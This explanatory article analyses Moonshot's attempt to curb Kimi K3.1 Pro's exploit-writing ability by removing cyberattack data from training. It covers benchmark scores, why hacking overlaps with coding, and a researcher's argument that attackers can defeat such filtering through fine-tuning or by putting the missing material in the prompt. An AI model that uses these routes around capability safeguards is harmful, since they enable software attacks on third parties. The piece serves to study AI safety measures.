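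### What a fall from 90.5% to 81.0% means

The test, called xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. According to Maier, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to get the target to run code of the model's choosing with the usual protections against such attacks switched on. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts.

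The same two scores can make the removal look minor or substantial:

- The success rate fell by 9.5 percentage points.
- In relative terms it fell by about 10.5%, since 9.5 ÷ 90.5 ≈ 0.105.
- The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%.

The doubling is worth taking seriously, because a score has little room to fall far on a test a model has almost mastered. A harder test might have shown a bigger difference. But an attacker cares more about how often the model succeeds, and it still succeeds on four out of five tasks.

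*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. The upgrade to K3.1 Pro added 47.7 percentage points but would have added 57.2 without the data removal, so Moonshot's measures cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

The scores also suggest that the test is very small. Five are public, and all of them match whole numbers of tasks out of 21:

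| Model | Score on xdev-bench-hard | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The only other totals below 100 that fit are 42, 63 and 84. If the total is 21, the measured effect of the removal is two tasks, which could easily be chance. The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

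The results also depend on allowing three attempts per task. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the other version on about 54%. A fourth attempt would then lift the released model from 81% to about 89%, nearly cancelling the effect of the removal. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would probably help less than this, but an attacker can easily retry when the target is a copy of the software on their own machine.

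Even with these weaknesses, Moonshot published a comparison that OpenAI did not report for gpt-oss, and did so for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models. Reuters calls the second version only "similar", so the two may differ in more than their data. Maier's account also gives no coding scores for the second version, so it is unclear whether removing the data made the model worse at programming. Any damage was not obvious, since the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, in Moonshot's own results, less than a percentage point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

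### Why hacking is hard to separate from coding

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug by making a program check the length of a message before copying it into memory. Other programmers can learn from the published fix how to write safer code, but attackers can also learn from it how to break into copies of the program that haven't been updated. A filter that deletes such text to keep the model from learning about the flaw also removes a basic lesson in programming.

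Dangerous biology overlaps less with ordinary biology than cyberattack material does with ordinary writing about software. Much of what Deep Ignorance targeted was experimental detail about particular viruses, which few people outside the field need and which usually contains specialist vocabulary. A blocklist can include "filoviruses", but blocking "payload", "injection" or "kernel" would also remove a lot of harmless writing about software.

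Practice makes the problem worse, because a model can try an exploit on a computer, see at once whether it worked and try again. It can therefore acquire the skill without having read about it. Checking a guess about growing a virus, by contrast, requires a laboratory. Much of the practice doesn't have to involve security, because finding a bug and exploiting one both require reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory about what is wrong, testing it and carrying on after failures. Irregular, which tested K3, thought the model trailed the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in working reliably and efficiently through long operations. General training on long coding tasks would improve that reliability and efficiency.

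Moonshot seems to have reached a similar view. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, reports that Moonshot's team concluded that better general coding data had improved the model's cyber capabilities. Colville infers that filtering slows such gains but doesn't stop them while general coding keeps improving.

Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 was similar. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company used only fine-tuning to make its previous model better at coding and agentic work, and the resulting model had improved enough at exploiting software that Z.ai tested it for safety before releasing the weights.

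This is probably the main reason Moonshot's removal did so little, but the late start and a filter that missed a lot may also have contributed. Moonshot could separate these explanations by training a smaller model with the same material removed from pretraining as well.

The two subjects may still be partly separable. O'Brien wrote in 2025 that he wanted to know how much offensive knowledge a developer could filter out without making a model worse at ordinary software engineering. He thought it might be difficult, but he had expected the same of biology. A commenter later argued to him that models are much better at spotting insecure code than at chaining several steps into a working exploit. If so, a developer could focus on removing exploit-building techniques and leave defenders most of what they need to find and patch flaws. The commenter added that most attacks hit systems that nobody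 is seriously trying to secure, where better tools for defenders don't help.

A developer could also avoid the problem by building narrower models. Sarah Edwards, a British MP, asked at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 why models meant for specific public-sector tasks have to learn from everything. That is a fair question about a model that answers housing benefit queries, but building narrower models doesn't help Moonshot, because its customers want a model that can code.

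### Outside tests and Moonshot's standard for release

Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, found that K3.1 Pro scored highest of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Colville. It also noted that the model, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, refused none of the questions on safety grounds. The scores confirm that the released model is strong at hacking, but outsiders can't check whether removing the data made it weaker, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version.

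Moonshot's internal test put DeepSeek V4.1-Flash slightly ahead of K3.1 Pro, so the order of the top open models depends on the benchmark. IT之家's table includes two more tests of exploit writing, and on both K3.1 Pro falls between GLM-5.3 and the closed models:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 30.4% |
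| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |

Moonshot says its aim is "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It doesn't claim to have made the model safe. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

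This standard's weak point is its comparison with closed models. The safeguards on a hosted service may keep a criminal from using a closed model's full ability. Nothing similar limits a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro, which didn't refuse anything in Artificial Analysis's tests. A slightly weaker model that always complies may be more useful to an attacker than the strongest model behind a classifier. The standard also lets Moonshot release something more capable with each new closed model, whether or not defenders have caught up.

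The model's size offers some protection. The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed copy needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. This would stop many amateurs from running the model themselves, but not from using a copy that someone else hosts.

A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The proposal was still open for comment, and the Reuters report does not suggest that it prompted Moonshot's decision. Colville reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI raised data filtering as a possible measure in September, and that a DeepSeek researcher said in November that the company was exploring limits on some capabilities.

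### O'Brien's second thoughts about filtering

O'Brien, who had led Deep Ignorance, responded to the news with a written warning that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. His own experiments had shown both weaknesses in 2025. He now worried that Deep Ignorance had been too optimistic, because it focused on what filtering could achieve when it should have concentrated on how an attacker would defeat it.

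O'Brien also withdrew the paper's argument, made in a footnote, that a model adds little for an attacker who already has a search tool. He now thinks he was too focused on the chatbots of summer 2025. He knows how to code, but he still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents because they do work that access to information alone would not do for him, such as running his experiments around the clock.

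In Moonshot's test, for example, a human attacker could also have the source code, the program and the hint. Most people couldn't turn them into a working attack on the Linux kernel, but the filtered model did so on most tasks.

O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve. He wants a model that can neither learn the dangerous material nor reason about it when someone supplies it, and he believes this needs new science rather than more of the known techniques. He urged open-weight developers to invest in tamper resistance immediately. He considers open models valuable to independent safety researchers and does not oppose them.

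One commenter questioned O'Brien's premise that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, asking which companies he meant and saying that few developers of open models seemed to mention filtering. The record mostly supports the commenter. OpenAI based its case for gpt-oss on a worst-case test, and Moonshot published a number showing how little its data removal had achieved. O'Brien's point about how such claims reach the public is stronger. He noted that Moonshot's results looked weak, while Reuters reported in its headline that the company had curbed the model's hacking ability. Someone who read only the headline would not learn that the new model is far better at hacking than the old one.

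Another commenter said that they had once been more pessimistic about filtering and had become more optimistic.

A third, more cynical commenter argued that the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to publish a poor model under the same name as a good one to get credit for openness. O'Brien replied that K3.1 Pro was hard to dismiss as inconsequential. The commenter said the model Moonshot was demonstrating might be impressive, but predicted that the weights due in November would not be.

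So far the prediction looks wrong. When Moonshot released the weights, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used the model for real work. Those sessions may have run on Moonshot's own servers, so repeating the tests on the downloaded weights would be a stricter check.
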